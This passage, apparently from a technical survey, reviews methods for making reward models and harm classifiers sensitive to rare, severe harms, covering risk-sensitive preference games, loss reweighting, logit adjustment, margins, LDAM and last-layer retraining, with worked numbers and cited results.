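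In the same single run, accuracy on safety pairs with dangerous requests that the assistant should refuse was 78.0% both with plain training and at ρ = 0.2. On pairs with harmless requests that merely sound dangerous, accuracy fell from 81.6% with plain training to 79.2% at ρ = 0.2, a difference that chance could explain.

Higher settings reduced performance on average and gave unreliable results. One run at 0.4 averaged 74.6%, the best result in its comparison, but the five-run average at that setting was 61.0%. A developer who trained only once at each setting could easily have chosen 0.4.

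These results show that a reward model can become more robust by one measure without becoming more sensitive to harm. They don't rule out that robust training could help with rare harms, because the harms in RewardBench's safety pairs are not especially rare or severe.

### Risk-sensitive preference games

Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026), in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, used harm data and looked closely at the worst cases, but they trained policies rather than reward models. In their risk-sensitive preference game, a policy plays against a copy of itself. Both answer the same prompt, and a judge model estimates the probability that people would prefer one answer to the other. Earlier methods of this kind maximise the average probability of winning, whereas Horwitz and colleagues draw eight opposing answers and give more weight to those the policy is most likely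 to lose against.

Suppose an answer has a 90% chance of beating each of seven opposing answers and a 20% chance of beating the eighth. Its average chance of winning is 81%. CVaR at 25% averages the two worst results and gives 55%. Horwitz and colleagues also used entropic risk, a smoother measure that includes every result but weights bad ones exponentially more. At their strongest setting, it gives 41%.

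They trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on PKU-SafeRLHF and tested it on four sets of prompts outside the training data:

- 100 prompts drawn at random
- 100 "conflict" prompts, where the preferred answer was not the safer one
- 100 prompts with violations at the highest severity level
- 136 prompts with violations at the mildest level

The evaluation compared each policy's answers with those of eight other models, including five versions of the model it started from and three unrelated chat models. An answer won only if it was both preferred and safer. The judge model used in training determined which answer was preferred, so the policies may have learned its biases. A separate cost model, not used in training, determined which answer was safer.

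The table gives the percentage of wins on the 12.5% of prompts where each policy did worst.

| Training | Random | Conflict | Severe | Mild |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 2.5 | 2.4 | 1.9 | 2.4 |
| Average payoff, one opposing answer | 27.1 | 33.8 | 57.2 | 50.8 |
| Entropic risk, strongest setting | 37.1 | 40.3 | 60.9 | 53.6 |
| CVaR at 25% | 36.8 | 37.2 | 56.5 | 49.4 |
| CVaR at 12.5% | 30.8 | 34.2 | 56.8 | 48.6 |

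Entropic risk improved the worst cases on all four sets. CVaR helped on random and conflict prompts but made little difference on severe ones. The uncertainty is large, around 10 points on random prompts, because 12.5% of 100 prompts is only about a dozen.

The comparison also favors the risk-sensitive policies because they trained against eight opposing answers per prompt, while the baseline in the table trained against one. Their batches also had to include at least four examples from each severity group. When Horwitz and colleagues gave the average-payoff method eight opposing answers, it performed about as well as the risk-sensitive policies on random prompts, so most of that 10-point gain probably comes from the extra answers. The risk-sensitive policies still had fewer bad results on severe prompts.

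Horwitz and colleagues report no loss in average performance. The policy trained with entropic risk beat its starting model 82.2% of the time on random prompts, and it was 1 to 3 points safer than the average-payoff policy. However, in their appendix, the highest average win rates came from average-payoff policies with eight opposing answers and from a policy trained with severity weights.

Horwitz and colleagues call that last policy group DRO, but its weights stayed fixed throughout training, at 1 for safe answers and 2, 4 and 8 for the three levels of harm. In the main comparison, it finished a few points below the risk-sensitive policies against every opponent, but it did better than the average-payoff baselines on the severity sets.

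Little of this carries over directly to reward models. The experiment applied the risk measure to opposing answers to the same prompt, whereas a reward model needs to handle differences between prompts and types of harm. Harm is also common in PKU-SafeRLHF, so the experiment didn't test how the method handles rare harms. A developer can more safely adopt the evaluation method, which reports results for the worst fraction of cases and for a separate set where harm and helpfulness conflict.

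For every policy with preference training, the worst cases were much better on severe prompts than on random ones. The severe prompts were easier, perhaps because obvious violations make it clear which answer is safer. Any method that gives more weight to examples with higher loss would therefore have moved weight away from the severe prompts.

### When high loss means a bad label

Minority-Aware Adaptive DPO, by contrast, gives less weight to pairs that are hard for the model to fit. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *When Preferences Diverge* to train image generators, assuming that such pairs often reflect mistakes or unusual tastes.

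It compares several versions of the model from different points in training and calculates two numbers for each pair. The first is how far the versions disagree with the label on average, and the second is how much their predictions vary. The product of the two is u, and the pair's weight is

1 / (1 + k × u)

where k is a positive constant. The method also asks for a wider margin on pairs with a low u. The reasoning is that networks learn common patterns before they memorise exceptions, so a label that still contradicts the model after some training is suspect.

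When Zhang and colleagues deliberately swapped 20% of the labels, the swapped pairs were concentrated among those with a high u. The swaps also erased about half of one generator's gain from ordinary DPO.

But correct labels on rare harms can look just like swapped labels. If full answers usually win, a pair in which a refusal beats a full answer contradicts the common pattern, and the model will rank that pair the other way for a long time. Focal loss would give the pair more weight and Minority-Aware DPO would give it less, but neither method has any information about whether the label is correct. Zhang and colleagues applied Minority-Aware DPO to pictures, where losing an unusual taste does little harm. In safety data, it could remove the few examples of a harm that the model most needs.

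Loss-based weights have a related problem when annotators disagree. If 27% of labels are randomly wrong, the rate estimated earlier for comparisons in BeaverTails, a group's average loss cannot fall below 0.58 for any model. With 5% errors, the minimum is 0.20. Once the loss of a well-labelled severe group falls below 0.58, group DRO will therefore shift weight to the badly labelled group, where no further improvement is possible. Developers can reduce this problem by estimating each group's lowest achievable loss and subtracting it from the group's measured loss before updating the weights.

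### When the worst-off group is small

The number of pairs matters as well as their labels. MaxMin-RLHF trains a separate reward model for each group of annotators, then trains the policy to maximise the reward of the worst-off group. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) shows that this works poorly when that group is a minority, because the group's reward model has little data and the policy therefore maximises an unreliable score. *SharedRep-RLHF* instead uses all the data to learn what the groups' judgments have in common, and reports win rates up to 20% higher.

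Those groups consist of people with different preferences, but small harm groups would cause the same problem. Random error in a group's average loss shrinks only with the square root of the number of pairs. If losses within a group typically vary by 0.8, an average over four pairs is off by about 0.4. That is more than the difference between the ordinary and moderate groups in the example, so group DRO would often raise the wrong group's weight. Moving averages reduce noise between batches, but they can't make up for having only 100 different pairs in total.

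### Choosing between fixed and loss-based weights

Fixed weights are the better choice when the developer knows roughly how much harm each error does, because the aim is then to reduce total expected harm. Group DRO reduces the largest group loss, regardless of how harmful that group's errors are. If the loss is higher on rude jokes than on poisons, group DRO gives more weight to rude jokes.

Multiplying each group's loss by the harm its errors cause doesn't solve this. If a severe error is 10,000 times as harmful as an ordinary one and the ordinary group's loss is 0.4, the severe group counts as the worst until its loss falls below 0.00004, which is impossible if even a few of its labels are wrong. Nearly all the weight would stay on that group, and the model would judge ordinary cases less accurately.

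Group DRO makes more sense among groups whose errors are about equally serious, when the developer can't predict which harms users will bring up most. A developer could set the total weight of all severe harms relative to ordinary pairs by how serious the errors are, then use group DRO to divide that total among the types of severe harm. None of the experiments above included this approach on a reward model. The approach would need audited labels, at least a few hundred varied pairs per group, a cap on the weights, and losses measured on held-out pairs.

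Without group labels, a developer is better off using high losses to choose pairs for people to read. In the example, the 10,000 pairs with the highest losses include all 100 severe ones, so one in a hundred of the pairs people read would be severe, compared with one in a thousand in a random sample. Readers could also correct doubtful labels as they went.

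## Logit adjustment and margins for rare harms

Logit adjustment shifts class scores instead of weighting examples. It works for a harm classifier with almost no changes, but little of the theory applies to a reward model, because a reward model has no classes.

### Deriving the offset from Bayes' rule

Suppose a photograph has an 80% chance of showing a cat and a 10% chance of showing a lynx. Cats make up half of the training images and lynxes 1%. "Cat" is most likely to be right, but balanced error weights a missed cat by 1/0.5 = 2 and a missed lynx by 1/0.01 = 100. Answering "cat" avoids an expected weighted error of 0.8 × 2 = 1.6, while answering "lynx" avoids 0.1 × 100 = 10, so "lynx" is the better answer under balanced error.

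In general, the best answer for an input x is the class y with the largest P(y | x)/P(y). Bayes' rule gives

P(y | x) = P(x | y) × P(y) / P(x)

and dividing by P(y) leaves P(x | y)/P(x). Since P(x) is the same for every class, the lowest balanced error comes from choosing the class that makes the input most likely, however rare that class is.

Ordinary training brings each class's logit f_y close to ln P(y | x), plus a constant shared by all classes. Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues (2020), in *Long-Tail Learning via Logit Adjustment*, therefore replace the division with a subtraction:

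adjusted logit = f_y − ln π_y

where π_y is the class's share of the training data. A developer can do this after training without touching the network, or add the offset inside the loss:

loss = −ln [ e^(f_y + ln π_y) / Σ e^(f_k + ln π_k) ]

where the sum runs over all classes k. Training then fits f + ln π to the imbalanced data, so f alone estimates what the probabilities would be if all classes were equally common. The developer uses f as it stands. Subtracting the offset again would correct for the same imbalance twice, and Menon and colleagues warn against it.

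The same loss can also be written as

loss = ln [ 1 + Σ (π_k/π_y) × e^(f_k − f_y) ]

with the sum over the wrong classes only. In the ordinary loss, the ratio π_k/π_y is missing. Including it has the same effect as requiring the right class to beat class k by an extra ln(π_k/π_y). If the right class makes up 0.1% of the data and the wrong one 99.9%, the extra gap is ln 999, or 6.9.

On ImageNet-LT, Menon and colleagues reduced balanced error from 53.1% to 49.7% by adjusting the logits after training and to 48.9% by adjusting them inside the loss. On iNaturalist, a large collection of species photographs, the same methods reduced it from 38.7% to 34.0% and 33.6%, respectively. Adjusting after training therefore achieved most of the improvement without retraining the model.

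They also multiplied the offset by a constant, τ. On a small ten-class dataset, the best τ reduced balanced error from 22.6% to 19.1% when they adjusted after training. They attributed this to networks often giving inaccurate probabilities, which τ can partly correct. Cortes and colleagues proved that when the offset is applied inside the loss, even with unlimited data, only τ = 1 guarantees the lowest balanced error.

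### Offsets in a reward model

Logit adjustment, applied literally, has no effect on a reward model, for the same reason that the balanced loss has none. The two possible labels on a shuffled preference pair are equally common, so the offset between them is ln(0.5/0.5) = 0. A developer has to tie the offset to something other than these labels.

Adding an offset based on the prompt's group doesn't change the score gap, because both responses in a pair answer the same prompt. If every score on prompts about poisons is raised by 6.9, for example, the 6.9 cancels. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states the general result that adding any function of the prompt alone leaves every Bradley-Terry probability unchanged. Best-of-N sampling still picks the same response. The best policy under the Kullback-Leibler penalty also stays the same, because rescaling the probabilities for each prompt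 removes the constant. The offset would affect only a fixed cutoff applied to scores from different prompts.

An offset survives if it depends on the response:

new score = score − λ × (1 if a detector finds the harm, otherwise 0)

If the detector flags one response and not the other, the score gap changes by λ. With λ at 6.9, a full answer to a would-be poisoner that scored 1.5 points above a refusal would score 5.4 points below it. The balanced-error argument doesn't determine the size of this fixed penalty, because it concerns choosing among classes for a single input, so the developer has to set λ based on how severe the harm is.

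The penalty also works only as well as the detector. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its chat models, describes a related rule that switched from a helpfulness score to a safety score whenever the safety score fell below 0.15. On Meta's safety test set, 89% of the responses below that threshold were unsafe, but the threshold caught only 55% of all unsafe responses. If 5% of a policy's responses to a dangerous prompt are harmful, and the detector catches 55% of those, 90% of batches of 100 responses would contain at least one harmful response that it missed. With a detector that catches 94%, 26% of batches would still contain one. Best-of-N sampling then selects a missed response if it has the highest score in the batch.

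False alarms are also a problem. With β at 0.5, a penalty of 6.9 makes a harmless response, such as what might be a toxicologist's correct answer about a safe dose, about a million times less likely relative to the others.

### A required score gap

Inside the Bradley-Terry loss, the adjustment becomes a margin m, a gap that the preferred response must exceed before the loss gets small:

loss = −log σ(score gap − m)

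A preference pair has no rival class whose frequency could serve as π_k, so the developer must choose a reference group, such as the largest one. If the margin m is set to ln(largest group's size/this group's size), 100 rare pairs in a dataset with 99,900 ordinary ones get a margin of 6.9. If each discrimination or child-abuse label in BeaverTails counted as one preference pair, the child-abuse group's margin would be 2.67 larger than the discrimination group's.

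*Adaptive Logit Adjustment Loss for Long-Tailed Visual Recognition* (2021) points out that, at the same logit, these losses give a larger gradient for an example from a rare class than for one from a common class. For preference pairs, the effect depends heavily on the current score gap. The table compares the size of the gradient from one rare pair under plain training, a weight of 999 and a margin of 6.9.

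| Current score gap | Plain loss | Weight of 999 | Margin of 6.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.5 | 0.82 | 817 | 1.00 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 500 | 1.00 |
| 1.5 | 0.18 | 182 | 1.00 |
| 7 | 0.0009 | 0.91 | 0.48 |
| 12 | 0.000006 | 0.006 | 0.006 |

A margin barely helps with pairs the model ranks incorrectly, because their push is already close to its maximum of 1. In the example where the model ranked all 100 rare pairs incorrectly, a margin would raise their share of the total push only from 0.27% to 0.33%. The margin matters more once a pair is ranked correctly, since it keeps widening a gap that plain training would leave as it is. At very large gaps, a margin of ln w has the same effect as a weight of w. The effect of margins may therefore fade in long training runs, as the effect of weights does, unless something stops the scores from growing.

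Margins also exaggerate weak preferences. When 80% of annotators prefer the safer response, a margin of 6.9 raises the reward gap that minimises the loss from 1.39 to 8.0. When only 55% prefer it, the best gap rises from 0.2 to 5.4, so a near-tie looks like an overwhelming preference. If 80% of the labels wrongly favour the less safe response, the best gap is −8.0. The margin never changes the sign of the best gap, so it can't correct a wrong ranking when the network already fits the labels well.

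A larger margin on harmful pairs could change how a reward model ranks responses to new prompts. Suppose the network roughly adds points for quality and subtracts points for harm. The larger margin would train it to subtract more for harm, so harm would outweigh a larger advantage in detail or tone. This is an inference, but it suggests basing the margin on the size of ordinary quality differences rather than on how rare the harm is. If those differences seldom exceed 3 points, a margin of 4 on severe pairs would be a sensible starting value, whether the group has 100 pairs or 10,000. A frequency-based margin would require a larger gap for the ten mild cases in the earlier example (9.2) than for the 100 catastrophic cases (6.9).

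### LDAM's margins

Label-distribution-aware margin loss, or LDAM, uses a gentler formula. Cao, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Imbalanced Datasets with Label-Distribution-Aware Margin Loss*, started from a bound on the test error of a class with n training examples, whose main term is proportional to

1/(γ × √n)

Here γ is the class's smallest margin on the training data. A class with few examples needs a larger margin to get the same guarantee. With two classes, moving the boundary away from one moves it towards the other, so the sum of the two margins is fixed. The total bound is smallest when shifting the boundary slightly either way gains nothing:

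1/(γ₁² × √n₁) = 1/(γ₂² × √n₂)

so each margin should be proportional to n^(−1/4). For the 24,006 discrimination labels and 1,664 child-abuse labels in BeaverTails, the child-abuse margin would be 1.95 times as large. For 99,900 ordinary pairs and 100 rare ones, the ratio would be 5.6. Cao and colleagues add that under more optimistic assumptions about how quickly errors shrink with more data, the exponent becomes −1/3, which raises the two ratios to 2.4 and 10.

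These are only the ratios between the margins, so the developer still has to tune their overall size. Cao and colleagues also fix the length of the vectors and of the final layer's weights, so the network can't satisfy the margins just by making all its scores larger.

The LDAM experiments covered text as well as images. In the text experiment, a small network learned to tell positive film reviews from negative ones using a training set with 90% of the negative reviews removed. With plain training, the network misclassified 70.8% of the negative reviews and 2.9% of the positive ones. Inverse-frequency weights changed these error rates to 42.1% and 5.2%, and LDAM with late reweighting changed them to 30.8% and 4.9%.

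Much of LDAM's benefit comes from the late reweighting. On a ten-class image dataset with a 100-to-1 imbalance, the LDAM loss alone reduced the error from 29.6% to 26.7%. Late reweighting with the same margin for every class reduced it to 24.9%, and late reweighting with LDAM's margins reduced it to 23.0%. Making the margin depend on class frequency therefore lowered the error by about two points.

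The argument for the fourth root doesn't transfer to reward models. It relies on moving the boundary between two classes, which amounts to adding a constant to one class's score. In a reward model that constant cancels, so widening the gap in one group doesn't automatically narrow it in another. The bound also assumes that the network classifies every training example correctly, which is unrealistic when annotators contradict one another. Menon and colleagues showed that without this assumption, LDAM may not minimise balanced error even with two classes. A developer can still try n^(−1/4) on preference pairs, but only as a rule of thumb.

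### Margins by strength of preference

The margins that developers have tested on reward models depend on how strongly annotators preferred one response over the other. For *Llama 2*, Meta asked annotators whether the preferred response was significantly better, better, slightly better or negligibly better. It tried a set of small margins for these four ratings (1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0) and a set of large ones (3, 2, 1 and 0). The table shows the percentage of helpfulness pairs that each reward model ranked correctly.

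| Margin | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better or unsure | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.1 | 66.9 | 59.8 | 54.5 | 62.5 |
| Small | 80.4 | 67.3 | 60.4 | 55.0 | 63.0 |
| Large | 80.7 | 67.5 | 60.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |

The large margins improved accuracy by 1.6 points where the preference was strongest and reduced it by 0.2 points where the preference was weakest. They also pushed scores towards two extremes, which Meta said could be a problem because reinforcement learning can be sensitive to the distribution of scores. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the Llama 3 team dropped the margin after seeing its benefit shrink at larger scale.

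Other results are mixed. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) found that an adaptive margin alone gave only minor gains on pairs with strong preferences, because the gaps in those pairs were already large, but adding a margin to all the data did help. *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance* (2024) recommends a margin that separates good responses from bad ones without overly penalising small differences in quality. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) also ties the margin to preference strength. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists a single fixed margin as a common extension of the loss.

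Strength of preference is a better proxy for severity than frequency is. An annotator who sees usable instructions for a nerve agent next to a refusal would probably call the refusal significantly better, and the pair would get the full margin even if such pairs are rare. But this works only if annotators notice the harm. Meta's comparison used helpfulness pairs, so it gives no direct evidence about harm.

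### Harm classifiers and cost models

Logit adjustment fits much better where a model decides whether a single response is harmful. With two classes, the whole correction is one number added to the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). In TWGuard's main training set, 7.18% of prompts were unsafe, so the shift is

ln(0.9282/0.0718) = 2.56

Adding 2.56 to the logit raises a probability of 7.18% to 50%, so doing this and keeping the threshold at 0.5 flags exactly the same prompts as leaving the probabilities alone and lowering the threshold to 0.0718. The order of the prompts doesn't change, so an adjustment after training can't make a two-class model better at telling harmful text from harmless text. Adjusting the logits inside the loss can improve this ability, because it affects what the network learns. A classifier with a separate yes-or-no output for each harm needs a separate shift for each. For child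 abuse, which accounts for 0.55% of the labels in BeaverTails, the shift is 5.19 and the threshold is 0.0055.

Logit adjustment turns the probability that a response is harmful into the probability that would be correct if half of all responses were harmful. For example, among responses that a well-calibrated classifier rates at 10%, one in ten is harmful. Adjustment raises their rating to 59%, but still only one in ten is harmful. A developer who wants to set the threshold by weighing missed harms against false alarms should therefore keep the original probabilities.

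The correction also carries over any error in those probabilities. If a classifier estimates a 2% risk for a response whose real risk is 10%, the correction raises the estimate only to 21%, and the system lets the response through. Menon and colleagues advise calibrating the probabilities first if necessary.

Bhat and colleagues found that a network's bias towards common classes can differ from the class shares in the training data. They measure the bias by averaging the network's predicted probabilities over that data. If the average were 5% for unsafe prompts instead of 7.18%, the shift would be 2.94. On a 100-class image dataset with a 200-to-1 imbalance, adjusting by class counts raised accuracy from 43.4% to 48.7%, while adjusting by the measured bias instead raised it to 49.6%.

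### When prevalence changes in use

To get the actual probability of harm in use, a developer needs a different offset. Bhat and colleagues give the general formula:

new logit = old logit − ln(share in training) + ln(share in use)

which is Elkan's correction in logarithmic form. For a classifier trained with 7.18% unsafe prompts and used where only 0.1% are unsafe, it lowers a rating of 10% to about 0.14%, while balanced adjustment raises the same rating to 59%. A developer who mistook that figure for a forecast would overestimate the risk about 400-fold.

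Some long-tail methods already use the class shares expected in testing. *Long-tailed Visual Recognition via Gaussian Clouded Logit Adjustment* (2023) describes one such method, LADE, which can handle imbalanced test sets. A developer can update the offset whenever the estimated prevalence changes, without retraining the classifier.

All these corrections assume that each class looks the same in training and in use. *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* (2023) argues that this assumption is weak for rare classes, because a few examples cannot represent the whole class. If a classifier's only training examples of poisoning are recipes for poisons, and users start asking for poisoning advice disguised as fiction, no offset based on prevalence will correct for the difference.

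Logit adjustment can overcorrect when labels are uncertain. Hong, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Tailed Partial Label Learning via Dynamic Rebalancing*, studied images with several candidate labels each, one of them correct. Logit adjustment made the network favour rare classes too much, even when the researchers supplied the true class shares. Early in training, the network could not yet identify the correct labels, so its bias towards common classes was smaller than the offset was meant to correct. Hong and colleagues instead estimate the current bias throughout training. The same overcorrection could occur in a harm dataset whose annotators list several possible categories for each response.

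Combining corrections can also overcorrect. In one experiment in *How Re-sampling Helps for Long-Tail Learning?* (2023), a network trained with logit adjustment reached 62.4% accuracy on common classes and 26.1% on rare ones. Adding class-balanced sampling raised accuracy on rare classes to 31.4% but lowered it on common classes to 48.7%, and overall accuracy fell from 47.2% to 45.0%.

### More recall, less precision in cell biology

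Dong and Zhong (2026), in *Rethinking Class Imbalance for Single-Cell Foundation Models*, compared losses for fine-tuning. Like reward model developers, they started with pretrained models, in this case three models of gene activity, which they fine-tuned to identify cell types. They tried six losses on three datasets with three random seeds, for 162 training runs. They counted a cell type as rare if it made up less than 5% of the training data.

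The table averages the results. The curve is the precision-recall curve, and a mean rank of 1 would mean the best F1 score in every setting.

| Loss | Recall on rare types | Change in F1 | Area under curve, rare types | Mean rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.639 | – | 0.712 | 4.56 |
| Inverse-frequency weights | 0.698 | +0.026 | 0.728 | 2.78 |
| Effective-number weights | 0.693 | +0.026 | 0.734 | 2.44 |
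| Focal | 0.645 | +0.002 | 0.719 | 3.44 |
| LDAM | 0.679 | +0.022 | 0.690 | 2.56 |
| Logit adjustment | 0.694 | −0.016 | 0.700 | 5.22 |

Logit adjustment raised recall on rare types by about 5.6 points, but its precision on them was the lowest of the six losses, 10.6 points below the best. Dong and Zhong conclude that it mainly moved the decision threshold and did little to help the models distinguish rare cells. The area under the curve, which was no higher than with plain training, supports this. Effective-number weights raised recall by a similar amount and also improved precision. LDAM improved both too, but it had the smallest area under the curve, so it is a doubtful choice for a harm classifier whose threshold will change.

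Dong and Zhong recommend logit adjustment only where missing a rare case is worse than a false alarm. Severe harms usually meet that condition, but, as with TWGuard, lowering a plain classifier's threshold may work just as well. Dong and Zhong used every loss at its default settings, so tuning could change how the losses rank.

Two cell types had only three training examples each, and none of the losses produced a model that identified them reliably. A simple classifier trained on the models' vectors did better than the models' own final layers, so the vectors still contained useful information about both types. But that classifier was trained on dozens of labelled cells from the test set, so the result doesn't show that three examples would have been enough.

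### Newer losses, and the missing test on reward models

In more recent theoretical work on balanced losses, Cortes and colleagues showed that even with τ = 1, logit adjustment can produce the wrong classifier when the size of a model's weights is limited. They proposed two alternatives. Generalized logit-adjusted losses keep the offset but change the shape of the loss. Generalized class-aware losses multiply each example's loss by the inverse of its class's share and rescale the logits by a class-dependent factor.

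The guarantees for ordinary logit adjustment and class-aware losses differ most when a class is very rare. If the rarest class has a share p, the bound for ordinary logit adjustment grows with 1/p, and the bound for class-aware losses grows with 1/√p. At a share of 0.1%, these factors are 1,000 and about 32. These are worst-case guarantees, and the measured differences were much smaller. On a 100-class image dataset with a 100-to-1 imbalance, balanced error was 61.5% with plain training, 56.2% with logit adjustment, 54.0% with the class-aware loss and 53.7% with the generalized logit-adjusted loss. With a 1,000-to-1 imbalance, the class-aware loss did slightly better than the generalized logit-adjusted loss. A developer could try both losses on a classifier of harm types, but the proofs apply to classes, not preference pairs.

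No published study appears to test frequency-based logit adjustment on a reward model. *PAFO* (2026) addresses a related problem with a different method. It starts from a reward model that mainly reflects the majority's preferences, then continues training copies of it on data from minority groups with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. These groups are users with different tastes, and the method needs group labels during training.

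## Decoupled training and separate harm models

Weights and margins affect the training of the whole network. Decoupled training limits the correction for rarity to the final layer, so it can work only if the backbone's features already distinguish the rare cases.

Kang, Xie and colleagues (2019) tested the idea on images in *Decoupling Representation and Classifier for Long-Tailed Recognition*. They trained a network on ImageNet-LT for 90 epochs without rebalancing. They then froze the backbone, reset the final layer and retrained it for 10 epochs on batches in which every class was equally likely to appear. The table gives accuracy in percent for this method and three alternatives.

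| Training | Common classes | Medium | Rare | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 65.9 | 37.5 | 7.7 | 44.4 |
| Whole network on balanced data from the start | 61.8 | 40.1 | 15.5 | 45.1 |
| Plain, then whole network retrained | 55.4 | 45.3 | 24.5 | 46.3 |
| Plain, then final layer retrained | 61.5 | 46.2 | 27.0 | 49.5 |

Retraining only the final layer lowered accuracy on common classes by roughly four points, about the same as balancing the whole network from the start, but it raised accuracy on rare classes by 19 points instead of 8. Letting the backbone change in the second stage lowered accuracy on common classes by more than ten points and improved rare classes less than retraining the final layer alone. *Deep Long-Tailed Learning* (2021), a survey, also lists plain random sampling as the best choice for the first stage. However, the backbone and the retrained layer may be poorly matched.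 *Feature Generation for Long-tail Classification* (2021) describes follow-up work that found such a mismatch and corrected it by adjusting the network's normalisation.

Kang and colleagues also found a correction that needs no retraining. Each class has its own vector of weights in the final layer, and these vectors were longer for classes with more images, which favours those classes. Dividing each vector by a power of its length raised overall accuracy to 49.4%. This correction can't help a reward model, which has only one such vector, because rescaling it multiplies every score gap by the same number and doesn't change any rankings. Retraining can help because it also changes the vector's direction.

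### When rare cases contradict the common pattern

Rare preference pairs often contradict a pattern that holds elsewhere in the data, such as that full, well-organised answers win. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) studies this situation with pictures of waterbirds and landbirds. Most waterbirds appeared over water and most landbirds over land, so a network could classify most pictures correctly from the background alone. The largest of the four combinations of bird and background had 3,498 training pictures, and the smallest had 56.

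A network trained on these pictures classified 73.8% of the worst group correctly. When the researchers replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, the figure was 93.7%. For a network that had never seen a bird on the wrong background, the figures were 38.4% with backgrounds and 94% without. Both backbones had learned to recognise the birds, but their final layers relied on the background.

Kirichenko and colleagues then retrained the final layer on a small held-out set with equal numbers of examples from each group. In their main comparison, accuracy on the worst group rose from 74.9% to 92.9%, and average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2%. They also tested the method on a model that labels online comments as toxic or neutral. They grouped the comments by label and by which identity, such as a religion, each comment mentioned. Worst-group accuracy rose from 55.6% to 70.1%, and average accuracy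 fell from 92.1% to 87.2%.

The text result shows that a frozen backbone does not always protect common judgments. JTT, which retrains the whole network on high-loss examples, reached 69.3% on the worst group and lost only one point of average accuracy, to 91.1%, while last-layer retraining lost five. Using medical data, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) found in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* that last-layer retraining can improve accuracy on the worst group but remains susceptible to misleading patterns.

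### Retraining a reward model's final layer

The final layer of a reward model typically computes score = w · h + b, where h is the backbone's vector for a prompt and response, w is a list of a few thousand weights and b is a constant. The constant cancels within a pair, so

score gap = w · (h of preferred response − h of rejected response)

and retraining w with the Bradley-Terry loss is the logistic regression on vector differences mentioned earlier. Neither Kang's group nor Kirichenko's tested a reward model, but their experiments suggest the following procedure.

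1. Before training, set aside most of the rare pairs and a few thousand ordinary ones, keeping all pairs from the same prompt together. Kirichenko and colleagues got much better results from held-out data than from reusing training data, probably because a network's vectors for examples it has memorised are unrepresentative.

2. Train the whole reward model on the remaining pairs with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss and no weights.

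3. Freeze the backbone, run it once over the pairs set aside and store the difference vectors.

4. Check that these vectors contain the necessary information, using the linear probe described below.

5. Combine the rare pairs reserved for retraining with an equal number of ordinary pairs. Kirichenko and colleagues drew ten such balanced sets, fitted the layer to each and averaged the ten results, which made use of more of the common data.

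6. Fit the new weights with a penalty for moving away from the old ones. The image researchers started afresh, but a reward model's old weights reflect what it learned from all the ordinary pairs, and a few hundred pairs cannot replace that.

7. Rescale the new weights so that ordinary score gaps keep their typical size, because reinforcement learning depends on it. Then test on rare and ordinary pairs that played no part in any earlier step.

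Retraining only w should disturb common judgments less than retraining everything, because the vectors stay the same and each pair's score gap changes by exactly (new w − old w) · (difference vector). A developer can calculate that change for every ordinary pair before using the model, or apply only half of the correction without further training.

Suppose the vectors had two features, quality and harm, with weights of 1 and −0.5. A full answer to a would-be poisoner scores 2 points higher than a refusal on quality, and its harm value is 1 while the refusal's is 0. The refusal's total score minus the answer's is −2 + 0.5 = −1.5, so the model ranks the pair incorrectly. Changing the harm weight to −3.5 raises this gap to 1.5. The gap does not change for pairs whose responses have equal harm values. But if a correct answer to a toxicologist's question has a harm value of 0.3, it loses 0.9 points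 relative to a refusal and may now rank below it.

The correction therefore affects ordinary pairs less when the backbone clearly separates the rare harm from harmless text that resembles it. This is less of a constraint for an image classifier, because each class has its own weights, while a reward model uses the same weights for every topic.

### Checking the backbone with a linear probe

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on a frozen network's vectors to find out what information they contain. Kirichenko and colleagues used one on images that combined an easy cue, a handwritten digit, with a harder one, such as a photograph of a car or truck. The harder cue determined the correct answer, and the digit was misleading. The probe recovered the harder cue accurately except when that cue was a complex photograph and the digit had matched the label in every training image.

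A backbone could likewise fail to learn a subtle harm if the fuller answer was preferred in every training pair. In those experiments, a 1% share of exceptions was enough to avoid such a failure. But the researchers did not test a smaller share, and the rare group in the earlier example makes up only 0.1% of the data. However, a reward model's backbone may already represent the harm from pretraining.

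To test a reward model, a developer can fit logistic regression to the difference vectors of some rare pairs and measure how many pairs from other prompts it ranks correctly. Accuracy on the pairs used for fitting is uninformative, because a linear model with thousands of weights can almost always fit 100 pairs perfectly. Held-out accuracy is also uncertain. For example, if the regression ranks 36 of 40 held-out pairs correctly, the 95% interval is about 77% to 96%. When the test is repeated with randomly swapped labels, held-out accuracy should be about 50%, and a much higher figure would indicate a mistake in the set-up.

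If the probe ranks 90% of held-out pairs correctly but the reward model ranks only 20% correctly, retraining the final layer is promising. The cell-type experiment described earlier is an example. If both do badly, the information is missing or not in a form a linear layer can use, and the developer needs more varied pairs and further training of the backbone.

If the refusal is the preferred response in every rare pair, a probe can score 100% by recognising refusals without representing the harm. The test should therefore also include harmless requests that the assistant should answer, and pairs in which both responses comply but one is more dangerous.

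### ArmoRM

ArmoRM comes closest to this design. Wang, Xiong and colleagues introduced this open reward model in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (2024). They started from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model already trained with the Bradley-Terry loss, froze the backbone, and trained a linear layer to predict 19 separate ratings, including helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. They then corrected each rating for its tendency to favour long responses.

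Wang and colleagues then trained a small gating network on ten preference datasets, again with the backbone frozen. The gate takes only the prompt as input and assigns each rating a weight, with the weights summing to one. The final score is the weighted sum of the ratings. They wanted safety to count heavily for prompts that could easily provoke an unsafe response and very little for requests for math help.

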